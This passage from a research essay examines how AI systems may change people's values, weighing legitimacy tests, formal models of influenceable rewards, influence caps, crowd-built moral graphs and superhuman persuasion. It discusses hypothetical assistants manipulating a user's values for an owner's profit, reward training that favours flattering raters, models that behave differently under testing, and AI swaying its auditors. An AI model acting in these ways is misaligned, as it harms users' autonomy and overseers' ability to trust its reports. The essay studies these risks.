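Ammann judges a value change by how far the person determined the process that caused it, and whether they could slow, halt or redirect that process. She calls a change that passes this test "legitimate", a term she borrows from political philosophy, where it concerns how an institution works rather than whether its decisions are good.

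Under this test, Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, so a company couldn't use the test to decide whether to switch the recommender off. Ammann presents the test as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education.

A company could pass the test too easily by offering controls that do very little. Suppose the platform has a "show me less of this" button, but the jazz videos return within a week. Finley could press the button repeatedly without redirecting what the platform shows.

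Ammann also argues that preventing legitimate change is a harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, even if it left their existing values alone. She cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds. In her example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant considers only what George already values, or tries to make him more predictable, he may never encounter anything that would lead him to value something new.

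One reader objected that people's basic values shouldn't change at all, and that what Ammann describes is change in values people hold for the sake of something else. But the reader admitted that people don't distinguish the two kinds of value well. An assistant that tried to preserve only George's basic values would have to guess which those were.

Another reader compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person and her better-informed future self might both endorse such a change, even though she couldn't interrupt it. Ammann took this seriously, since people are sometimes better off committing themselves for a while. But she doubted that everyone has a single better-informed self, and she didn't see how anyone could find out what it would accept. She accepts losing some good changes here, as she does with the button that would make everyone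 oppose war.

The test can allow more of these changes than the reader supposed. Suppose a biologist spends the winter at an Antarctic station that no aircraft can reach until spring, and comes to care more about solitude than about her career. She can still notice the change, argue with herself about it and write to her friends, so she keeps control of what she values even though she can't leave. The objection is stronger for something like a single large dose of a psychedelic drug, which may suspend her judgement while it works. She can't redirect the change halfway through, so we would have to rely on what she permitted beforehand.

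### Letting people set the rules

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference people can have about their own preferences. Meta-preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires, are about which preferences to have. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. A man might want to become more patient but not want his phone to make him more patient without telling him.

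Franklin and colleagues think AI systems should respect both, because a bad method can make a change unacceptable even when the person likes the result. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influence because its victims can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable.

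This test is attractive partly because it lets different people set different rules. One user might enjoy arguing about ethics with an assistant, while another wants only facts. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, but they complained of bias in opposite political directions. Someone who objects to influence because she expects it to favour the other side might not mind it from a system that shared her politics, in which case her preference is partly about the content of the influence.

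The main difficulty is that people's preferences about how their preferences may change can also change. Suppose Ines tells her assistant never to argue with her about religion. It obeys, but for a year it is warm and helpful, and occasionally mentions how much other users enjoy such discussions. Ines lifts the ban, and the assistant then argues her out of her faith by a method she now accepts. She had a reason to lift the ban if the assistant earned her trust by being accurate about other things, but not if it just wore down her caution. To tell the difference, we would need her preferences about how her rules may change, and those could change as well. Holding her to her original rule would stop this regress but also stop her from learning that the rule was too strict.

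A partial remedy would be to forbid the assistant from influencing the rules that govern its own influence, and to let Ines relax those rules only after some time away from it. This wouldn't help much if she relied on similar systems for everything else.

Asking people for their rules can also shape the answers. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often form preferences on the spot. For example, they view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. A company will probably get more permission by asking "May we help you grow?" than by asking "May we change what you care about?"

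### When the AI's actions change the person's values

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when an AI system tries to satisfy a person whose values depend on what the system does. They begin with a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

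Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same step differently, and the designer has to choose which version's scores to add up.

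In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes (or remains) a conspiracy theorist. If it doesn't, he goes back to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Converted Bob scores them at −100 and 100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Whose values count | Always show | Never show | What the system does |
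|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's current values at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Converts him |
| Bob's initial values, if he starts ordinary | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's initial values, if he starts converted | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Keeps him converted |
| Bob's final values | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Converts him |

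If each step is scored by Bob's values at that step, the system accepts one bad step to get many good ones. Over *H* steps, converting Bob scores 100(*H* − 1) − 100 and leaving him alone scores 10*H*, so converting him scores higher when there are three or more steps. If his final values are used instead, converting him scores higher even with a single step, because that step is scored by the values he has after conversion.

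Using Bob's initial values protects him only if he starts out ordinary. If he starts out converted and later happens to recover, the system will convert him again. Serving a person's initial values can even lead a system to change them. In another example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although once he is a poet he scores every step at −10.

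The argument that converting Bob is best because 800 is more than 100 assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which was also a problem for Pettigrew's averages. It also rewards exaggeration, since ordinary Bob could protect himself by claiming that conversion would be 10,000 points worse for him, and converted Bob could then claim even more in its favor.

The same numbers fit a case that most people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has some energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. If her two selves give the same scores as Bob's, no formula that uses only the scores can protect Bob and still help Diana. A process criterion would depend on how the system influences each of them, which the model leaves out. Carroll and colleagues suggest a richer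 model in which people could score changes in their own reward functions. That would bring in preference-change preferences, along with the problem Ines has.

They compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Besides current, initial and final values, these are:

- **Natural shifts:** use the values the person would have had without the system. It would still push Derek into poetry.
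- **Constrained current values:** satisfy current values, but leave them to develop exactly as they would have without the system. This rules out good influence as well as bad.
- **Short-sightedness:** consider only the next step. The system would still serve clickbait, which pleases people at once and disappoints them later.
- **Privileged values:** treat one set of values as correct, such as those of an idealised self. Somebody has to choose the set.
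- **ParetoUD:** allow only policies that every version of the person the system could bring about would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among those, pick one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another.

None of the eight definitions avoids both unwanted influence and excessive inaction. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each definition for five small examples and judged whether it was acceptable, while acknowledging that readers might disagree. Only constrained current values and ParetoUD never produced a policy they judged undesirable, mainly because both left people alone. However, in one example, ParetoUD made Charlie, who drinks less water than he would like, more anxious about dehydration so that he would drink more. The researchers found this hard to assess.

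ParetoUD also blocks useful actions, because it gives a veto to selves that may never exist. If a system could turn Bob into someone who thinks vaccines are poison, that possible Bob can stop it from sending the actual Bob a vaccination reminder. The more ways a system has of warping people, the less ParetoUD lets it do for them. This is reassuring when the system is dangerous, but it would make a capable tutor or therapist nearly useless.

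Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks roughly optimize for users' current values, since each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies are closer to optimizing for final values, which creates an incentive to flatter the raters. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem of changing selves.

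### Caps and safeguards

Another approach is to limit how much a system may change anyone, without deciding whose values should count. *Constructive Alignment* calls this bounded influence. It measures the distance between how a person's preferences would develop with the system and how they would develop under some baseline. The system must stay within a total budget, *B*, and no single step may exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>. Both limits are necessary. If researchers scored how much a man cares about privacy from 0 to 100, a limit of 0.1 points a day would sound strict but would still let the system move him 36.5 points in a year.

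Nobody can observe what a particular person would have valued under the baseline, but experiments can estimate this for groups. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment with one condition meant to make moral judgements stricter, another meant to make them more lenient, and a control condition. The shifts lasted 14 days, which is short for a value, and new information might explain them. But the control group gives a baseline for the average participant, so a company could use this design to check whether its chatbot usually stays within a cap on such shifts.

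A more basic objection is that a cap restricts the amount of change regardless of its quality. If an AI tutor had helped Daniel to love jazz, he might have reached the cap in a month, while a patient manipulator could stay under it. *Constructive Alignment* partly answers this by making the cap one of five conditions. The others require that changes be coherent, endorsed on reflection and well grounded in evidence, and that they leave people more capable under uncertainty. A cap seems most useful as a backstop, since it limits the damage even when nobody recognises a change as corruption.

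*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over what people prefer, the stronger the requirements should be for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and a chance to contest what it does. Stronger disclosure requirements make sense, but endorsement becomes weaker evidence as the system's influence grows, as Elsa's case showed. The paper also calls for independent measures of well-being, which don't rely on the user's approval in the same way. If Finley slept badly and stopped seeing friends after becoming obsessed with jazz, that would be a warning sign even if Finley were delighted. Somebody would still have to decide what to measure, which again requires judging the content of values.

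### Asking other people which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, rely on other people's judgement of the new value. They wanted to combine many people's values into a target for training AI models. Averaging the values would ignore that people learn, so they asked participants which changes would count as learning.

Five hundred Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone who wants to know which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices she had made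 herself and what she had paid attention to. It turned her answers into a "values card", a short list of things she pays attention to because they matter to her for their own sake.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether each person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against something else. When most participants agreed that a move made the person wiser, the researchers added it to a "moral graph".

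For example, participants judged that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser about motivating a child, because both values aim at a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity serves that aim better. They saw no such gain in moving from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call this second change a shift in focus.

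The finished graph had 85 values and 100 agreed moves, and the judgements formed only one small loop. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their own was placed fairly. An appendix describes the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim.

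This test gets Marta's case right, because hardly anyone would say that becoming cruel had made her wiser. But it gets Hugo's kidnapping wrong. Most people would call mercy wiser than enjoying a debtor's fear, so his change would count as growth. The graph records how people's values changed but not what caused the change, so it also needs a process criterion.

Agreement is also a doubtful substitute for correctness. Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't rely on any ultimate justification, and their definition concerns what a person *considers* wiser. Like other tests that rely on common opinion, theirs could have counted against the first people to reject slavery. The best reply is that the graph doesn't reward popularity alone. The researchers ranked values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, in which a value gains if people judge it wiser than another value that already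 ranks highly. "Informed Autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in this ranking as more judgements came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that the method can pick up relevant experience that a vote would miss, though it doesn't show that these women were right.

Some of the agreement may also come from the interviews. The rules in *Who's in Charge?* exempt conversations in which an AI helps a user articulate values she already holds, which is what these interviews are meant to do. In the transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print, a Christian participant begins by calling abortion murder. GPT-4 eventually offers her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objects that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in false religions. GPT-4 assures her that the card is only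 for conversations with her, which is misleading, because the cards go into a shared graph. She accepts it for fellow Christians only, but the printed card doesn't include that restriction, so the people who later judged it never saw the part they were most likely to reject.

The stories raise a similar worry because GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The near absence of loops is some evidence that participants were judging the values, but it could also mean that GPT-4 told consistent stories. Researchers could check by having GPT-4 write an equally good story for the opposite move, in which a parent grows out of igniting curiosity and learns to instil discipline. If most people approved of that too, their votes would be very weak evidence of which values are wiser, because they would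 mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

This check will matter more if the method develops as its inventors hope. They suggest that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values to the graph, with people judging whether each step is a gain in wisdom. The AI would then be writing the stories people use to make that judgment.

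## Does any test hold against a superhuman persuader?

If an AI writes the stories that people use to judge its proposals, it may persuade them whether or not the proposals are good. The problem would be worst with a superhuman persuader, a hypothetical AI that could persuade most people of most positions through conversation alone. People can recognize manipulation by cults and kidnappers from their use of drugs, threats or lies, but a superhuman persuader wouldn't need these methods.

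### Ruth and the animals

Ruth has cared about animal suffering since she was a child. She doesn't eat meat and gives part of her salary to a charity that inspects slaughterhouses. Most evenings she talks to an AI assistant. One night it tells her that it thinks she gives too much weight to animal suffering, and asks whether she would like to discuss this. She says yes, and they return to the subject many times over the next eight months.

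Everything the assistant tells her about animals and farms is true, and she checks much of it. It never frightens her, and it drops the subject whenever she asks. By the end, she still believes that pigs feel pain, but she no longer minds what happens to animals or sees their pain as a reason to do anything. She cancels the donation and tells her sister she is glad to have thought it through.

Two different assistants could have produced exactly these conversations. A careful assistant argues only for conclusions it has good grounds for, and would have encouraged Ruth to keep caring about animal suffering if the arguments had supported it. An indifferent assistant could have talked her into almost anything, and chose this conclusion because its owner sells chicken. The table assumes that Ruth has the indifferent assistant and that animal suffering matters, so the change is a corruption.

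| Criterion | Can the indifferent assistant satisfy it? | Can Ruth check it? | What does it still rule out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Yes, by arguing for the endorsement too | Yes, but she judges by her new values | Cravings and habits she disowns |
| Both selves endorse the new value | No, unless her earlier self was already wavering | Yes, if she wrote down her earlier view | Most corruption, but also much growth |
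| No resistance to the process (Christman) | Yes, if each step looks reasonable to her | Partly, by rereading the conversations | Influence she would have stopped if she had noticed it |
| No bypassing (Mele) | Yes, by working through her reasoning | Mostly | Drugs, brainwashing, overnight reversals |
| Reasons-responsiveness of her own thinking | Yes | Partly | Changes that no argument could have prevented |
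| Reasons-responsiveness, counting the assistant as part of the process | No | No | Persuaders that would have won whatever the reasons were |
| Advance endorsement of the method | Yes, by asking first | Yes | Methods she had refused |
| No hidden influence or falsehood | Yes | Mostly | Lies and secret tactics |
| No indifference to her reasons (Klenk) | No | No | Arguments chosen only because they work |
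| Power to stop or redirect the change (Ammann) | Yes, if she never wants to stop | Yes, by taking a month off | Compulsion and dependence |
| A cap on influence | Yes, by going slowly | No, though a company can estimate it for groups | Large, fast shifts |
| Approval by her idealised self | No, if that self would see the mistake | No | Values that rest on errors |
| A correct new value | No | Only by relying on a disputed view | Bad values, however she came by them |

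The indifferent assistant can pass nearly every test that Ruth can carry out herself. The exception is the rule that a person must endorse the new value both before and after the change, which would also have prevented the man from learning to respect foreigners. The other tests the assistant fails depend on which values are correct, or on what it would have done in other circumstances. Ruth can't determine either from the conversations.

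Ruth's own explanation of the change wouldn't help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers asked people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had weakened after talking to an AI what they had found persuasive. The 584 people whose answers were coded overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic tailored to them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. This is reassuring about conspiracy theories, where most of the evidence is on one side, but Ruth would also credit facts and logic whichever assistant she had.

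Unfair selection is also harder to detect in the assistant's arguments than in Owen's news stories. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. Owen could have checked his news stories against the crime figures, but Ruth has no such total to compare the arguments with. If the assistant spent forty evenings on problems with caring about animals and two on reasons to care, that might be a distortion, or it might reflect how strong the arguments are. To tell which, she would already need to know whether she should care about animals.

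Still, to pass all the tests Ruth can run, an assistant would have to tell the truth, go at her pace and let her leave. Most of the manipulation that people have suffered from other people would fail at least one of these tests.

### Why wrong arguments might win

In 2018, Wei Dai argued that even well-meaning AI systems could corrupt people's values. As part of that argument, he suggested that human values may fail on unusual inputs. Attackers can fool machine-learning systems with specially designed inputs, called adversarial examples, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He had in mind bad behaviour all around the familiar cases, rather than a few rare flaws. People dispute whether values can give wrong answers at all, since values are themselves the standard, but Ruth's case shows what Dai may have meant.

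Suppose the assistant asks Ruth about the insects her car kills. If she hits 50,000 a year, and each one's suffering counts a thousandth as much as a dog's, then her driving is as bad as running over 50 dogs a year. Ruth can't believe this, so she gives up the principle that suffering matters regardless of whose it is. A few weeks later she applies her new view to pigs. The argument has led her to treat pigs according to her reaction to insects, though she had thought about pigs for most of her life and about insects for one evening. She could just as well have concluded that insects feel almost nothing, or that she should drive less.

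Dai described several ways AI could cause such mistakes without anyone intending them. It could give people new powers so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist. An AI trying to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for whatever fools them. If people asked it for moral arguments, it might also produce ones that are "wrong but extremely persuasive".

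People could also use AI to change each other's values on purpose, and Dai thought that attack would be easier than defence. An attacker can measure success easily, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in ways that benefit him, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by practice. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to measure success at that. Ruth could cut herself off from everybody, including friends who might be repeating what an AI told them, but Dai pointed out that this would be very bad for her moral development.

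He also thought that people with simple, certain values would have an advantage. A man who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block any message that might change his mind. Ruth thinks she might be wrong about animals, so she has reason to keep listening.

### Can reasoning protect her?

Rohin Shah, who summarised Dai's posts in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the problems were real and neglected. But in the discussion under one of the posts, he called the comparison between people and machine-learning systems weaker than it seems. He argued that people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, so they should be able to notice when they face something like an adversarial example. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but it wasn't obvious to him that explicit reasoning would. He pointed out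 that reasoning has worked well in settings very different from the one humans evolved in, whereas machine-learning systems can fail on inputs very close to their training data.

This is a good reply, but its best examples probably come from science and engineering, where a bad argument eventually leads to a visible failure, such as a bridge collapsing. If Ruth reasons badly about pigs, no such failure will expose the mistake. Dai answered that explicit reasoning may eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. Before then, it can often be wrong. He also thought that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, which are persuasive but mistaken arguments.

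Another defence is Dai's idea of using intuition and reasoning to check each other, but he didn't expect it to be enough. Both can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons her way to what she already wants, or she can be so confident in one that she overrides the other. He thought the check often works against human manipulators, though it sometimes fails, as with cults and conspiracy theories, and that it would probably fail under much stronger pressure.

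Ruth's check would have worked best on the evening of the argument about insects, when the conclusion may have felt wrong although she couldn't find the mistake. By the eighth month, her feelings about animals had changed along with her opinions, so they no longer conflicted with the argument. Intuition can protect people from a patient persuader only if they treat early unease as a reason to stop and talk to somebody else, even when they are losing the argument.

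Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted in the same discussion that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. But he doubted that the comparison with machine-learning systems was useful, because the solutions available for people seemed quite different to him.

A later commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, and that people are already immune if they can. But people who can identify these situations may do so too late. Ruth might recognise a bad argument after three years and a long talk with a vet, by which time she could have raised her children to think as she does now.

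Shah considered deliberate corruption part of a wider danger from competing AI systems, which he compared to the risk of nuclear war. He preferred to avoid the situation altogether, but said this seemed very hard and that he had no great answer.

### What being convinced is worth

An invented example shows what Ruth can learn from the fact that an argument convinced her. Suppose she starts out thinking that a proposed new value is as likely to be sound as not. When a friend argues for it, she adopts it with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. If she does adopt it, the probability that it is sound rises to:

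0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 per cent

Her judgement is far from perfect, but it is worth something. A superhuman persuader, by contrast, might get her to adopt a sound value with probability 0.98 and an unsound one with probability 0.95. Then the figure is:

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51 per cent

Her conviction now is almost no evidence for or against the value, so she should be about as confident in it as she was before the conversation. If she had put the chance that animals don't matter at 10 per cent, she should still put it at about that. After eight months it won't feel like 10 per cent, though, so she would need to have written the number down at the start and be willing to trust it over what now seems obvious.

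With these figures, she would learn more if she were *not* convinced. The probability of that is 0.02 for a sound value and 0.05 for an unsound one, so it would lower the chance that the value is sound from 50 to about 29 per cent. But it would happen only about once in 29 attempts.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues more generally that AI will become far more persuasive than humans and may not be reliably truthful. If such AI is common, the paper argues, people will lose much of their justification for beliefs they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which removes the grounds for a belief without showing it to be false, as when someone looking at a wall that looks red learns that a red lamp is shining on it.

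If the same is true of values, the damage will extend to innocent conversations. Ruth's sister may urge her to care about animals again, using arguments the sister got from her own assistant. Ruth then has less reason to trust the arguments that might have restored her concern for animals, and people in general lose one of the main ways their values improve.

### Testing the persuader instead

If Ruth's conviction is such poor evidence, she could ask what the assistant chooses to argue for. Suppose that it would argue for a value with probability 0.9 if the value is sound and 0.1 if it isn't. Keeping the other invented figures, the chance that a value is sound, given that the assistant argued for it and convinced her, is:

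0.9 × 0.98 / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 90 per cent

The starting odds are even, so they don't affect the result. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assistant's choice of side. Ruth could have reached 90 per cent on the first evening, as soon as she knew which view it favoured. The eight months of argument added less than half a percentage point.

Ruth would therefore be relying on the assistant much as a music student relies on a good teacher, which can be a respectable way to acquire a value. But she believes she adopted the value because she followed the arguments. An honest assistant would have told her that its arguments would probably have convinced her either way, and that her best evidence was its own reliability.

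To rely on the assistant sensibly, Ruth would need to know what it aims at. The developer could publish what it trained the assistant to do, but good aims wouldn't be enough. An assistant that sincerely wanted to help her but was wrong about animals would argue just as well as one that was right. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 describe how well the assistant judges which values are sound, and a sincere assistant could still judge badly.

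Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives some reasons for optimism about AI's judgement. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick, and humans already know many things they can't directly verify. These reasons suggest that AI could become competent, but much depends on training. If professional philosophers grade an AI's arguments, it learns to produce arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not the arguments are correct. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and penalise the AI whenever a grader approves a wrong answer, but the hard questions about values don't have known answers.

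Ruth might also ask whether the assistant could have argued the opposite. That is fairly easy to test by telling it to persuade similar people to care more about animals. A superhuman persuader would, by definition, succeed. This would confirm that being convinced by it means little, but the careful assistant could do the same, just as an honest barrister could have argued the other side.

It is more useful to know whether the assistant *would* have argued the opposite. Testers can investigate this by changing a detail that should make no difference. For example, they could run 1,000 conversations in which the assistant's instructions mention that its owner sells chicken, and 1,000 in which they say soya instead. If the assistant argued against caring about animals in 700 of the first set and 200 of the second, the owner's business would be affecting its moral advice, and people could agree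 on that even if they disagreed about how much animals matter.

A test like this can expose an indifferent assistant but can't show that an assistant is careful. Even if the results were the same in both sets, the assistant might be biased in some other way, or consistently wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls a model can decide which positions it will and won't argue for, so the owner's policy could also determine the results. And the assistant might behave differently when nobody is testing it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

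### Who checks the checkers?

An auditor who reads all eight months of Ruth's conversations will read the same arguments she did. If those arguments persuade nearly everyone, they will probably persuade the auditor, who may then report that Ruth's change was reasonable. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that AI systems with bad objectives could sway the people who audit them.

One precaution is to keep the auditor away from the arguments. In the chicken and soya test, a simple program could record which side the assistant took in each conversation, and the auditor would see only the totals. Investigators could also examine how the company trained and instructed the assistant without asking the assistant to explain itself. These methods protect the auditor only on questions that counts and records can answer, and anyone who wants to know whether the arguments about animals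 are good still has to read them.

Ruth could instead ask a second AI to watch the first. In a later discussion with Dai, another participant hoped that an AI could recognise one-sided persuasion. It might tell Ruth that a different set of messages would have convinced her of the opposite view, and ask whether she still wanted to read the first AI's messages. Dai replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the AI could always give this warning, and Ruth couldn't safely read the counterarguments it found. He added that her friends might become afraid to send her any arguments, in case her AI talked them out of their views.

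Dai seems right about the danger of reading the counterarguments. But the warning could help Ruth even if she never reads them. She would learn from it that she would have been convinced either way, which she needs to know to avoid trusting her conviction too much. The warning becomes useless only if the AI attaches it to everything, including her sister's honest opinion.

The second AI may also have the same weaknesses as the first. In the 2018 discussion, Shah mentioned that adversarial examples tend to work on neural networks of different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Arguments may differ from images here. But if two assistants learned from similar text and similar graders, their agreement that animals don't matter would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached that view independently.

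### Could anything persuade that well?

The invented figures are for a persuader that succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. A sceptic may reply that no persuader could be that successful, so Ruth's problem is imaginary. *Sophistry on steroids?* cites research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and argues that some worries about AI persuasion may be overblown. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since made that comparison out of date for typed conversations about policy. Even in those experiments, about half of the initial opponents were not persuaded, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers checked months later. A value held since childhood is presumably harder to change than an opinion about a policy.

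There are also reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive an AI can become. Humans have tried to persuade each other and resist persuasion for as long as they have had language, so they may already have defences against most kinds of verbal persuasion. Some sceptics also reject Dai's claim that persuasion is easy to measure. A company can't see after each reply whether a user's values have changed, and it would have to wait months to see whether a change lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues needed thousands of paid participants to measure effects on opinions. These difficulties would slow down training an AI to change values, although an attacker who only wanted donations or votes could measure those more directly.

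Those who expect superhuman persuasion reply that different people are vulnerable to different persuaders. One person resists every salesman but falls for a preacher, while another does the reverse. An AI that could play whichever role suited its listener would be more persuasive than any single human, without discovering any new technique. This is plausible, but the AI would first have to work out which role to play, and some people may resist them all.

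Opinions differ widely on the overall danger. The participant who suggested the warnings put the chance that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, at roughly 1 in 1,000. That was about a hundredth of the participant's figure for AI systems that don't try to do what their users want. One reason for the lower figure was that people would have to choose to use AI for persuasion, and the AI would also have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion. Dai thought the danger from AI systems that don't try to do what their users want was only one to five times as great as the danger from persuasion. The participant described such numbers as very fake.

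However, the sceptic's reply doesn't make Ruth's conviction good evidence, because the calculation depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose a much weaker persuader succeeds with probability 0.30 when a value is sound and 0.29 when it isn't. If it convinces her, the chance that the value is sound is again about 51 per cent. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where accuracy made little difference to persuasion, people were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The experiments didn't compare sound values with unsound ones, but the results suggest that persuasion can be insensitive to truth even when it is far from irresistible.

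A weaker persuader does leave more people unpersuaded. Most of Ruth's friends would still care about animals, and they could ask her what had happened and notice if her answers were poor. That protection depends on who else the assistant talks to. The main worry in *Sophistry on steroids?* is that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use in moral and political discussions. If Ruth's friends all use the same assistant, a modest push in each conversation could leave fewer of them able to see what is wrong with her answers.

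The assistant may not need to win an argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman is the wrong model for AI persuasion. It predicts that trusting the AI will be in people's interest, and that the main question will be whether they notice when something is off and care enough to pursue it. A commenter objected that this describes a temptation to defer to a competent system, which has little to do with persuasion. That is a fair objection to the word, but the distinction makes little difference to Ruth. If the assistant had been right about her taxes, her back pain and her difficult boss for three years, she might have accepted its view of animals in one evening. She could check its record on taxes, but that record would be very weak evidence of its judgement about animals.
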